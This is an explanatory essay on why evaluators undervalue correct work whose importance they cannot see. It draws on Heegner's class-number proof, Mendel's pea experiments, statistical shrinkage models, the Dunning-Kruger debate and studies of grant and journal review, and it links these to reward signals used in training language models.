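# How evaluators undervalue correct work whose importance they cannot see

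## What it means to undervalue correct work

Evaluators undervalue correct work when they score it lower than its importance warrants. An evaluator may be a journal reviewer, an editor, an exam grader, or a computer program that marks answers. Evaluators also make the opposite error of passing work that is wrong. Scientists know undervaluation mostly through stories about neglected discoverers. It has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence too, because developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on very large numbers of scores from other programs.

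### A proof that readers took for wrong

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a Berlin radio engineer who had taken up mathematics seriously in his forties and stayed on the edge of the profession, published a paper that settled a question from 1801. Whole numbers break into primes in only one way, as 12 does into 2 × 2 × 3. This can fail when the square root of a negative number is added to the system. With √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and it equals one exactly when factorisation stays unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss had conjectured that his tables of such systems were complete. In the modern version of the problem, nine systems with class number one were known, and by 1934 mathematicians had proved that there could be at most one more. Heegner's paper contained a proof that there are only nine.

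Most mathematicians discounted Heegner's paper, *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (title translated). Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed it in 1954 for the German reviewing journal *Zentralblatt*, wrote that he found the proofs unintelligible in several places. More than half a century later, *Zentralblatt* commissioned a second review, in which Patterson (2011) judged that neither Schoeneberg nor the reviewer for the journal's American counterpart had tried very hard to follow the argument.

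The mathematician Harold Stark came across Heegner's paper in 1963 as a doctoral student. In *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, Stark (2007) recalls that a conference in Boulder that year reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. The usual complaint was that the class-number proof relied on an unproved conjecture of Heinrich Weber. Heegner did use the conjecture elsewhere in the paper, but the class-number proof did not need it, and Stark calls the charge "absolutely false".

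Alan Baker in 1966 and Stark in 1967 published solutions that the field accepted. Within about two years, Stark, Bryan Birch and Max Deuring had gone back to the argument of Heegner, who had died in early 1965, and found it essentially sound. However, Goldfeld (1985) notes in *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields* that Heegner's paper contained some mistakes, and credits Deuring with filling a gap.

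The doubters also had better reasons than snobbery. According to Patterson, Heegner's paper was the first to rest the solution of an open problem entirely on a theory called complex multiplication. Earlier users of the theory could confirm most of their conclusions another way, and the literature on it contained errors. Heegner also wrote tersely and used outdated terms. Patterson suspects that the leading German mathematicians would have worked harder on the paper if an established figure had written it. Hardly anyone could have checked it easily. Birch (2004) writes in *Heegner Points* that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate the achievement.

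The same paper contained a second result, which was received differently. A congruent number is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, 6 is the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and 5 is the area of the triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves a remainder of 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is a congruent number. Birch describes this part as clearly correct, and says nobody realised it contained the beginnings of a valuable new method.

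The method was a way to construct points with rational coordinates on elliptic curves (curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation), where earlier mathematicians had mostly had to search for them. Birch took it up after 1966, simplified it, and lectured on it in Rome, Paris, Kyoto, Moscow and Harvard, to little response. Even he undervalued it for a while, and he writes that with hindsight he should have seen that the theory was worth developing for its own sake. In 1983 Benedict Gross and Don Zagier proved a theorem about these "Heegner points". As Goldfeld explains, the theorem supplied the missing piece for solving Gauss's problem for every class number, up to a finite amount of computation. Readers had neither doubted nor used the half of the paper that contained this method, though it helped to generalize the result in the other half.

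### A paper that readers saw and passed over

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed pea plants from 1856 to 1863. When he crossed a pure yellow-seeded line with a pure green-seeded one, all the offspring had yellow seeds, but about a quarter of the next generation had green seeds. He explained such ratios by proposing that elements pass from parent to offspring without blending. He presented the work in two lectures in early 1865 and published it in 1866 in the proceedings of the local natural science society. The paper became the founding document of genetics only after three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, published similar results in 1900.

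Some botanists had seen Mendel's article before its rediscovery. *Mendel and Darwin* (Fairbanks, 2019) reports that he obtained forty offprints, and *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* (Vyskot and Siroky, 2022) says that he sent the article to botanists and institutions across Europe. The Royal Society's catalogue of scientific papers listed it. The botanist Hermann Hoffmann quoted parts of it in 1869, and *Gregor Mendel & his Precursors* (Zirkle, 1951) notes that Wilhelm Focke's 1881 book on plant hybrids mentioned Mendel fifteen times. Charles Darwin owned Focke's book, but the pages that summarise Mendel's experiments are still uncut in his copy. Popular accounts sometimes speak of about three citations before the rediscovery, but one historical study is titled *Eleven references to Mendel before 1900*.

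Carl von Nägeli, a professor in Munich who read Mendel's pea results, was the leading researcher on natural plant hybrids. *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* describes him as the person best able to see the relevance of those results. He and Mendel exchanged letters for years, and Mendel reported that Nägeli met his ideas about peas with "mistrustful caution". Nägeli thought much more highly of Mendel's later experiments on hawkweeds, Nägeli's own specialty. Nobody knew then that hawkweeds can set seed without fertilisation, producing offspring that copy the mother.

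Nägeli doubted that Mendel was right, which complicates historians' usual presentation of Mendel as the pure case of missed importance. *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* quotes an objection from Nägeli's private notes that a plant bred out of a hybrid still carries half of the other form in its body, so it must sooner or later start to vary again. Missed importance better describes the response of Focke, who summarised the experiments in his book, and of the local audience, whose newspapers praised the lectures. Neither saw anything in the results that called for further work.

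### Correctness, significance and the four outcomes

Work is correct if it has no errors by the standards of its field. Its significance, or importance, is how much it changes what others can know or do. Work can easily have one of these qualities without the other. A flawless proof can be a routine exercise, while Heegner's paper started a new area of research despite its mistakes. An evaluator who has checked every line of a paper may therefore still know almost nothing about its significance.

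If "deserving" means both correct and important, a yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes:

| | The work is deserving | The work is not deserving |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts it** | Correct acceptance | False positive |
| **Evaluator rejects it** | False negative | Correct rejection |

A false negative can occur because the evaluator sees an error that isn't there, as with the class-number proof, or because the evaluator finds no error but doesn't care about the result, as with the congruent numbers. Undervaluation also comes in degrees, since many evaluators give scores instead of verdicts. Heegner and Mendel both published their work, but their readers valued it at a small fraction of its worth.

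False positives are much easier to count than false negatives. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts and prints 100. An auditor can count the false positives by rereading those 100 and identifying specific mistakes. To count the false negatives, the auditor would have to trace the other 900, some retitled and some never published, and then wait, possibly for decades, to learn which ones other people could build on. Even then, the auditor would miss any valuable idea that nobody built on because nobody had read it.

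Historians know what Heegner and Mendel had achieved only because of later work. Baker and Stark solved the same problem as Heegner, and other botanists repeated Mendel's results. Without that work, rejecting both men's findings would probably still look correct today. These famous cases prove that false negatives happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

### Noise and bias

Evaluators also disagree with one another, and the disagreement has two very different components. Noise is error that averages out over many judgments. Bias is error that leans one way and does not average out. In symbols, if a paper's true worth is $v$, the score from reviewer $i$ is

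$$s_i = v + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is the lean that all the reviewers share and $e_i$ is that reviewer's private error, as likely to be high as low. Averaging over $n$ reviewers shrinks the private errors by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, provided they are independent. If a single reviewer is typically off by 2 points on a ten-point scale, the average of four is off by about 1 and the average of sixteen by about half a point. The lean $b$ stays exactly where it was.

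Adding reviewers therefore reduces only noise. Heegner's paper had two official reviewers and was discussed at a conference eleven years later, but the extra opinions did not help because the readers shared an unfamiliarity with Weber and a distrust of the theory. Averaging errors across papers can also hide bias. A panel that scores ordinary papers slightly too high and unusual papers far too low may have an average error of zero, so finding its bias requires looking at the unusual papers separately.

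### Citations as a yardstick

All of this presupposes some way to learn a work's true worth, $v$, which nobody can observe directly. The usual substitute is the number of later papers that cite the work. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, expressed the hope behind this measure in 1970 when he asked whether scientists would have ignored Mendel if the index had existed a hundred years earlier (recounted in van Raan and Winnink, 2017, *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?*). Citation records make it possible to search for thousands of cases of delayed recognition, including the extreme cases known as sleeping beauties, papers that draw almost no attention for years and then a great deal.

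Citation counts are an imperfect measure, and some of their faults bear directly on undervaluation. A paper that many people already cite is easier to find, so it collects more citations. Counts also depend on the size of the field, since a specialty with fifty active researchers cannot cite anything a thousand times a year. The most troublesome fault here is that counts depend on the prestige of the venue. If acceptance by a famous journal itself brings readers, accepted papers will be cited more than rejected ones even when the two groups are equally good. Comparing their citations will then make the journal's judgment look too good and false negatives look rarer than they are.

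A citation is also a poor sign of what the citing author thought. Focke's fifteen mentions of Mendel, for example, would have looked respectable in a citation index. In the opinion piece *Publish or perish*, a scientist admits to always trying to cite friends, and complains that review articles draw citations away from the original papers and that people may cite a work because it is wrong.

Van Raan and Winnink offer a small test of whether citations reflect usefulness. They studied 44 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science that other scientists had barely cited for ten years but that at least one patent had cited. The number of citations from later papers did not correlate significantly with the number of patents that cited the work, or with how often other patents cited those patents. With only 44 papers, about half of them cited by just one or two patents, they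 could easily have missed a weak correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a citation count, which records importance to people who write papers, as a measure of importance in general.

### Training by reward

This applies to AI because modern language models learn partly from an evaluator's scores. A language model writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities determined by a very large set of adjustable numbers inside the model. Training changes these numbers. In an early stage, the model learns to predict existing text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and an evaluator gives each one a numerical score called the reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable.

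Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The procedure makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. The number comes without an explanation, and a good answer that the evaluator marked 0 becomes less likely along with the bad ones.

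Much therefore depends on where the number comes from. One source is human preference. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model can then score new answers without further human input. Yang and colleagues describe this as a transfer of human judgment into a reusable evaluator. Any leanings those people had can transfer too.

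Mathematics and programming allow a firmer check. A verifier can compare the answer with a known solution, run the code on a set of tests, or apply the rules of a formal proof system. The result need not depend on reputation or writing style. A verifier that could read Heegner's argument, written out in full, would have checked it the same way whoever had written it. But this kind of verifier measures only correctness, so a routine lemma and a proof that opens a new field both receive a score of 1.

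For essays, research plans and other work without a fixed answer, developers often use an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers, sometimes against a list of criteria. An AI judge can draw on far more text than any one reviewer has read. Nobody in 1952 knew Weber's *Algebra* well enough, a gap that a model trained on the book might have filled. But its judgments of importance come largely from text written by people, who overlooked Mendel's work for a third of a century. Yang and colleagues stress that scores from both reward models and AI judges are proxies for what the developers actually want.

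Whether the missed importance that historians find in science also occurs in these reward signals is an empirical question. Another is whether it will become more common. Yang and colleagues note that once tasks approach or exceed the difficulty that experts can handle, evaluators may need a model's help to assess the answers reliably. If AI output keeps improving, more of it will reach evaluators who are in the same position as Heegner's readers, and they may undervalue a larger share of good work.

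## How uncertainty hides importance from a fair evaluator

An unprejudiced evaluator can still undervalue important work if they can judge importance only roughly and know it. When a paper seems extraordinary to them, they should suspect that the impression is partly due to error, since extraordinary papers are rare and misjudgments are common. So they lower their estimate towards the average. This is good statistical practice, but it undervalues the best work the most.

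### The discount for doubt

Suppose that the significance $v$ of the works in a field follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of the works then lie between −1 and 1, and only about one in 740 reaches 3. The evaluator cannot see $v$ and gets only a signal,

$$s = v + e$$

where $e$ is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The shared lean $b$ from the earlier formula for reviewers' scores is zero here, because this evaluator is fair. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, describe this as the classical statistical view of reviewing, in which a reviewer further from the topic may simply make larger errors, though their own grant experiment turned up patterns that noise alone does not explain.

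Signals differ from one work to the next for two reasons. Real differences in significance contribute a variance of 1, and the evaluator's errors contribute a variance of $\sigma^2$. Real differences therefore make up a share $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of all the variation, and the best estimate keeps exactly that share of the signal:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}$$

"Best" here means that no other rule has a smaller average squared error. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the mean.

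Suppose a contribution has significance 3 and an evaluator accepts any work whose estimated significance is at least 1.5. If the work is in a familiar area, $\sigma$ might be 0.5. The weight on the signal is then 0.8, so the signal must be at least 1.875 for the work to be accepted. The work is rejected only if an error puts the signal more than 1.125 below the true value, which is 2.25 standard deviations. Its chance of acceptance is about 99%.

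Now suppose the work is just as important but unfamiliar, with $\sigma = 2$. The weight falls to 0.2, so the signal has to reach 7.5. A work of significance 3 reaches that only with an error of at least 4.5, which is again 2.25 standard deviations, but this time in the work's favour. Its chance of acceptance is about 1%.

If the evaluator took every signal at face value, the important work would be accepted 77% of the time. But a quarter of all unfamiliar works would also be accepted, and their average significance would be about 0.57, far below the bar. A journal that did this would soon be known for printing strange papers of little value.

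### What more reviewers add

The obvious remedy is to ask more reviewers. If four reviewers make independent errors with $\sigma = 2$, the error in their average signal has a standard deviation of 1. The weight on that signal rises to 0.5, so the average has to reach 3, and the work of significance 3 has an even chance of reaching it. The average signal from sixteen such reviewers is as accurate for an unfamiliar work as one reviewer's signal is for a familiar one.

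Reviewers who read the same textbooks probably don't make independent errors. Suppose that half of each reviewer's error variance comes from a blind spot they all share. Then four reviewers raise the chance of acceptance only to about 8%, and an unlimited number would raise it only to about 14%. If they share the whole error, extra reviewers don't raise the chance at all.

| Who judges the work of significance 3 | Standard deviation of the combined error | Weight on the signal | Chance of acceptance |
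|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, familiar work | 0.5 | 0.8 | 99% |
| One reviewer, unfamiliar work | 2 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Four reviewers, independent errors | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Four reviewers, half the error variance shared | 1.6 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Four reviewers, identical errors | 2 | 0.2 | 1% |

The table also assumes that somebody pools the raw impressions before discounting them. Real reviewers are more likely to discount privately and submit cautious scores. An editor who averages four cautious scores and keeps the same bar of 1.5 is discounting the combined evidence of four reviewers as heavily as if it came from one. The average raw signal must still reach 7.5, but the average error is now only half as variable, so an error large enough to lift the signal that high almost never happens. The chance of acceptance drops from 1% to about three in a million. In this setting, adding honest and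 independent reviewers lowers the paper's chance of acceptance unless the editor knows how to undo their caution.

### Underrated at the top, overrated at the bottom

Fair evaluators do not underrate unfamiliar work in general. In the model, the average estimate is correctly 0 for both familiar and unfamiliar work, and works given an estimate of 1 have an average significance of 1. The discount moves estimates closer to 0. With $\sigma = 2$, works of significance 3 get an average estimate of 0.6, and works of significance −3 get an average of −0.6. The evaluator underrates the first group by 2.4 points and overrates the second by the same amount.

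Which of these errors does damage depends on how high the bar is. A bar of 1.5 admits about one familiar work in 21, but only about one unfamiliar work in 2,500. If the evaluator sets the bar at −1.5 to weed out only the very worst work, an unfamiliar work of significance −3 gets through about 99% of the time, while a familiar one gets through about 1% of the time. So the model predicts missed importance mainly where selection is severe, as with prizes and journals that reject most of what they receive.

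A fair evaluator who is unsure how important work is will tend to score it too close to the average, which is easy to mistake for prejudice. Historians look for neglected work that turned out to matter, and such an evaluator will have scored nearly all of it too low. An auditor would also need to check whether the same evaluator scored forgotten bad work too high. A biased evaluator, such as a reward model with typicality bias (a preference for familiar text over equally good but less usual text), would not offset its harshness in this way.

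However, the formula assumes that unfamiliar work varies in significance as much as familiar work does. It may vary more, if departures from established methods produce both more failures and more breakthroughs. If the significance of unfamiliar work has a standard deviation of 2, the correct weight is $4/(4+4)$, or 0.5, and a single reviewer with $\sigma = 2$ would accept the work of significance 3 half the time. If it does vary this much, an evaluator who doesn't know it will discount unfamiliar work far too heavily while believing they are only being careful. An evaluator who has rejected most unfamiliar work will also have trouble finding out how widely it varies.

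### Works that look the same

Enough independent noisy signals will eventually reveal the truth, but sometimes there is no signal. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats an evaluator as something that sorts its inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. Because the evaluator's verdict depends only on what it perceives, it must give the same verdict to any two inputs that produce the same perception.

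The result is close to a definition and its proof takes one line, but it implies that fair scoring can greatly undervalue an important proof. If a hundred correct proofs look equally routine to an evaluator, the evaluator has to give them all the same score. Suppose ninety-nine lead nowhere and have significance 0, while one contains a method of significance 3. The most accurate common score is their average, 0.03, which is 2.97 too low for the important proof and 0.03 too high for each of the others. Breaking the tie at random would favour the important proof one time in a hundred, the same as any other. Adding more evaluators who see no difference would not help either, however independent they are.

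Readers of Heegner's result on congruent numbers were roughly in this position. They could tell that it was correct, but they could not distinguish it from an ingenious result that would lead to no further work. Studying the proof harder without learning anything new would probably not have helped. They needed to learn something that made the method stand out, and Birch's later work eventually supplied it.

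### Whether judging takes the skill of doing

Mahran's rule does not specify which works a particular evaluator will confuse. Psychologists have proposed that people cannot reliably recognise good work in a field where they could not produce it. In *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence* (2003), David Dunning and colleagues call poor performers "doubly cursed" because they lack the skill needed both to produce right answers and to notice wrong ones. Kruger and Dunning introduced the idea in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), where they also applied it to judging other people.

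They tested it by giving 84 Cornell University students a grammar test of twenty questions. Some weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back to mark five other students' tests and estimate how many questions each had got right. The weaker students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, against 0.66 for the stronger students. Over the five tests, the weaker markers were off by a total of 17.4 questions and the stronger ones by 9.2.

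This is direct evidence that skill helps in judging others, but the study was small and the difference in correlations only just passed the usual test of significance. Both measures also count errors in either direction, so they don't show whether the best tests suffered most. There is reason to expect that they did, because a student who marks by their own answers gives a perfect test as many points as their own test deserves. The weaker students had averaged 9.2 out of 20, so a typical one of them would give a perfect test about 9 points, and would give 20 to a test with all the same mistakes as their own.

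In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave half of 140 students a short lesson in solving a type of logic puzzle. Those students, especially the poor performers, then judged their own earlier answers much more accurately. This suggests that lacking the skill was a cause of their misjudgment, though the students were judging their own work, not someone else's.

### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

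The 1999 paper became famous for its findings on self-judgment. The worst performers overrated themselves the most, while the best slightly underrated themselves. This pattern is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, and critics have argued for years that much or all of it is a statistical artefact.

Their argument resembles the noisy-signal model. If people have only a rough idea of how well they did, sensible guesses will cluster near the middle, so the worst performers will guess too high and the best will guess too low. This can happen even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging themselves. Fortune (2023) gives the marks from a test of twenty logic questions. The lowest quarter averaged 10 and the highest quarter 17, and both groups guessed about 14, so their errors were fairly similar in size. The famous lopsided graphs appear when students rank themselves against their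 classmates. The bottom quarter's average rank is by definition about the 12th percentile, so if its members guess a little above the middle, they are wrong by about 50 points on average.

Critics also object to using one test both to sort people into groups and to check their guesses about their own scores. A student who has bad luck on the test falls into the bottom group and also appears overconfident. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answers that other researchers have avoided this problem by sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. He also cites two studies of more than 3,500 people each, in which the model that best fitted the errors included the assumption that poor performers were worse at telling whether an answer was right.

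Chess offers a cleaner test because tournament players have public Elo ratings based on many games. According to APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Patrick Heck and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 rated players and found that they overestimated themselves by 89 rating points, with the largest errors among the weakest players. By the standard formula, a player rated 89 points above another should take about 62% of the points in a match between them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that a year later at least 90% of the overconfident players had still not reached the rating they thought they deserved, so a lag between improvement and ratings probably does not explain most of the overconfidence.

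The chess result makes it hard to dismiss the effect as an accident of one noisy test, but it is weaker evidence about how people judge others' work. A weak player who claims a higher rating may simply be vain, and a vain person can still judge a stranger's paper well. The statistical criticism also applies only in part to judgments of others. The grammar experiment used the markers' own scores only to divide them into groups, and measured their accuracy by comparing the marks they gave with other people's results. Bad luck on a marker's own test can't produce a poor correlation with five other tests. The small marking study is therefore better evidence about judging others than the much larger literature on self-assessment.

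### Recognising people better than oneself

Other evidence suggests that people can judge skill they don't have. Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect* describes a 1989 study of surgical residents by Donald Risucci and colleagues. The residents' ratings of themselves were unrelated to their scores on standardised board exams, but ratings from supervisors and from equally inexperienced fellow residents were strongly related to those scores. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) cites the same study as a sign that people often see others more clearly than themselves.

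The residents probably had an advantage over a reviewer with a single manuscript, because colleagues see one another work for a long time and notice whose answers the senior surgeon confirms. Recognising an able person from a record of results takes much less skill than recognising the value of one new idea. A chess player who loses ten games in a row to the same opponent knows that the opponent is stronger, even without understanding any of the winning moves.

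Dunning has called the narrower problem of spotting an expert above one's own level the Cassandra quandary, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say* summarises experiments in which people readily agreed on who had performed worst but failed to recognise who had performed best. The article gives no sample sizes or scores, so it supports the existence of this asymmetry but not an estimate of its size. It also describes a simulated election by the sociologist Mato Nagel, in which no voter could recognise a candidate's leadership skill as better than the voter's own. Candidates only slightly better than average always won. Because the simulation assumes that voters have this limitation, it shows what the quandary would lead to but is not evidence that the quandary exists.

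Shared misconceptions could explain why people judge the best performers less accurately than the worst. Dunning's example is the value of a £100 bond after twenty years at 5% annual compound interest. The right answer is £265, but people who think the bond earns the same amount each year confidently answer £200. To them, £265 looks like a mistake. An answer of £9,000 would look like a mistake to everyone, so people with different levels of skill can agree on who did worst and still fail to recognize who did best.

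When most people share a misconception, pooling their opinions makes it stronger. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns that the "wisdom of crowds" misleads when too few members can identify the best idea. Patton and Dunning (2026), in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, report that Americans asked in which season the Earth is closest to the sun are about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% correctly choose winter. If people like these marked someone else's correct answer, a single marker would pass it 15% of the time, a panel of three voting by majority about 6%, and a panel of nine less than 1%.

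An evaluator who knew where the misconceptions were could abstain, or discount their own opinion as the fair evaluator in the model does. Expertise doesn't seem to give that knowledge. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* reports work by Han and Dunning in which experts gave more right answers than laypeople but were at least as confident in their wrong answers. Patton and Dunning also describe unfinished experiments in which people judged whether scientific headlines were true. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at spotting true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. If that carries over to reviewing, greater expertise would reduce false positives more than false negatives.

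### When checking is easier than producing

Judging work does not always require the skill to do it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some patience, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A sudoku solution is easier to check than to find. A programmer who could not have written a sorting routine can run it and see whether the list comes out in order, and a formal proof checker can verify proofs it could not have found.

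Kruger and Dunning's tasks lack this gap. To judge whether another student chose the right wording for a sentence, the marker has to know the right wording, which is the same knowledge needed to answer the question. Their result should therefore apply much better to work that has no separate test than to work that includes a way to check it. Many scientific papers contain both kinds of work. A referee can repeat a calculation they couldn't have thought of, but needs their own expertise to judge whether an experiment controlled for the right things.

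Quick checks of this kind establish correctness. The right-angled triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has an area of 5, and a schoolchild can confirm that it is right-angled by squaring the sides. Finding such triangles is much harder, and for some areas it took new mathematics. But the check gives the same result whether the triangle came from a lucky guess or from a method that would help settle Gauss's problem thirty years later.

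## How reviewers score novel work

When a referee reads a paper, nobody can yet observe how important it will be. Researchers who study reviewing therefore often look at novelty, or how far a work departs from existing work, because they can measure it immediately. The usual measures count unusual combinations, such as two keywords that no earlier paper has used together or two journals that papers rarely cite together.

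Novelty is a poor measure of significance. A study of how opera affects the thyroid glands of newts would score as very novel but probably wouldn't be significant, while a paper that overturns an accepted result using the field's ordinary tools could score as conventional. So if reviewers mark novel work down, that is only indirect evidence that they miss importance. To show that they do, the marks would also have to be lower than the work deserved, and some of the work would have to be important.

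### A grant competition turned into an experiment

Boudreau and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this subject, inside a grant competition for research on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short, single-author proposals, each describing a hypothesis and an approach. The best twelve won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second round worth $1 million.

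The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty. On average, each had published about 100 papers. About a third had published on the disease area, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. The review was triple-blind, so evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who the other evaluators were, and authors did not know who was judging them.

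A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from Medical Subject Headings, the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, contains 66 pairs. The researchers ranked the proposals' novelty by the share of each one's pairs that had never occurred together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. They also measured how far each proposal lay from the evaluator's field by comparing its terms with those on the evaluator's own papers.

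Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest pairings scored about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores.

Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals and fell among the more novel ones, with most of the fall in the most novel fifth. When the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal.

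Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so to estimate its effect with other things equal, the researchers had to adjust for topic, length, references, figures and the author's record. They had the necessary data only for authors from the host university, which left 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. With about 14 evaluators per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals, and every evaluator of a given proposal faced the same degree of novelty. The raw correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03. If scores rise and then fall as novelty increases, the two trends could partly cancel out in that correlation, but the large penalty still depends on the adjustments. In its favour, the estimate hardly changed when the researchers added further controls for the author's record.

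In the 2012 draft of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues made the stronger claim that the penalty for novelty was uniform. They put it at 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places among the 150 proposals. They also reported that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty.

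### Noise, self-interest or limited understanding

Boudreau and colleagues compare three explanations for these patterns. The first is that evaluators saw unfamiliar work less clearly. Such noise alone cannot explain the patterns, because it would have spread the scores more widely around the same average, whereas the average shifted with no change in spread. The second is that evaluators marked proposals down because they felt unsure of them. This could explain the low scores for very novel proposals, but it should also have lowered scores for proposals far from the evaluator's own field, which were higher.

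Self-interest could raise or lower scores, since evaluators might promote their own specialty or hold back rivals. A proposal that is both novel and close to the evaluator's own work should be the most threatening, but the researchers found no extra effect of that combination. They also found no sign that senior evaluators responded to closeness differently from junior ones. The estimate for the combination was −0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.1, so the data don't rule out a penalty of two points. The test counts against self-interest as the main cause, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

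The remaining explanation is limited understanding, which the researchers call bounded rationality. On this account, experts notice more in a proposal near their own field, and much of what a casual reader overlooks is flaws. It also holds that when a proposal departs entirely from existing knowledge, even experts misread it because they interpret it through what they know of other work. Of the three explanations, only this one fitted both findings. But it is flexible, because if experts had scored nearby proposals more generously, one could have said that they notice hidden merits.

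The researchers admit that very novel proposals may really be worse on average, since they never observed how good any proposal was. They argue that if novel projects failed more often but occasionally succeeded spectacularly, evaluators should have given them a wider range of scores, and they did not. But their favoured explanation, that evaluators cannot understand novel proposals, undermines this argument, because such evaluators would also have trouble telling the future successes from the failures. The researchers themselves wonder whether evaluators can perceive this kind of potential at all. It therefore remains unclear whether the low scores were deserved.

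Other research on grants mostly supports this. Tartari and Kolympiris's *Peer review for science funding* (2022) describes a study of a Swiss programme in which scientists with a history of novel research were more likely to apply but less likely to win. It also cites field experiments in which reviewers became more conservative after sharing information with each other. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding's *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (2018) reviewed 105 papers and concluded that peer review probably works against innovation. However, it graded the evidence only "suggestive", which on its scale means too little for a clear conclusion.

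### Forty-nine journals and the opposite result

Journals seem to treat novelty better. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analysed confidential review files from the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and from 47 physical science journals. The files covered about 27,000 manuscripts, including many rejected ones.

They measured novelty through reference lists. For every pair of journals that a manuscript cites, they compared how often the two really appear together in the literature with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random:

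$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation of expected}}$$

If shuffling would put two journals together 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and they actually appear together 60 times, then $z = -4$ and the pair is unusual. A manuscript with many references has hundreds of journal pairs. Its novelty depends on the 10th-percentile score, which is near those of its most unusual pairs, and its conventionality depends on the median score. A manuscript can therefore be high in both, as might a genetics paper that mostly cites genetics journals but also cites a few from fluid mechanics.

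Journals accepted manuscripts in the top fifth for novelty 5.9 percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth, compared with an overall acceptance rate of 32%. The same gap for conventionality was 19.9 points. The manuscripts that did best were generally both novel and conventional. *Cell* was an exception, since it accepted conventional manuscripts less often. Manuscripts that drew on an unusually wide range of journals did worse overall, so a few surprising sources seem to help more than a broad mixture.

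Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The outside reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though those at the physics journals slightly favoured novelty. Among manuscripts that reviewers had liked equally well, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the gap was 18 points. These files give little support to the complaint that conservative referees block new ideas, though they also don't show referees making a special effort to favour such ideas.

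Editors' tastes matter a great deal at elite journals. Editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of submissions to *Science Advances* without consulting reviewers, according to the University of Vermont's description of a 2026 analysis of more than 110,000 submissions. Authors from the most prestigious institutions had an acceptance rate of 11.6%, compared with 3.4% for those from the least prestigious. The researchers could not judge the manuscripts themselves, and lead author Sam Zhang says they don't know how much of the gap reflects novelty and quality rather than status.

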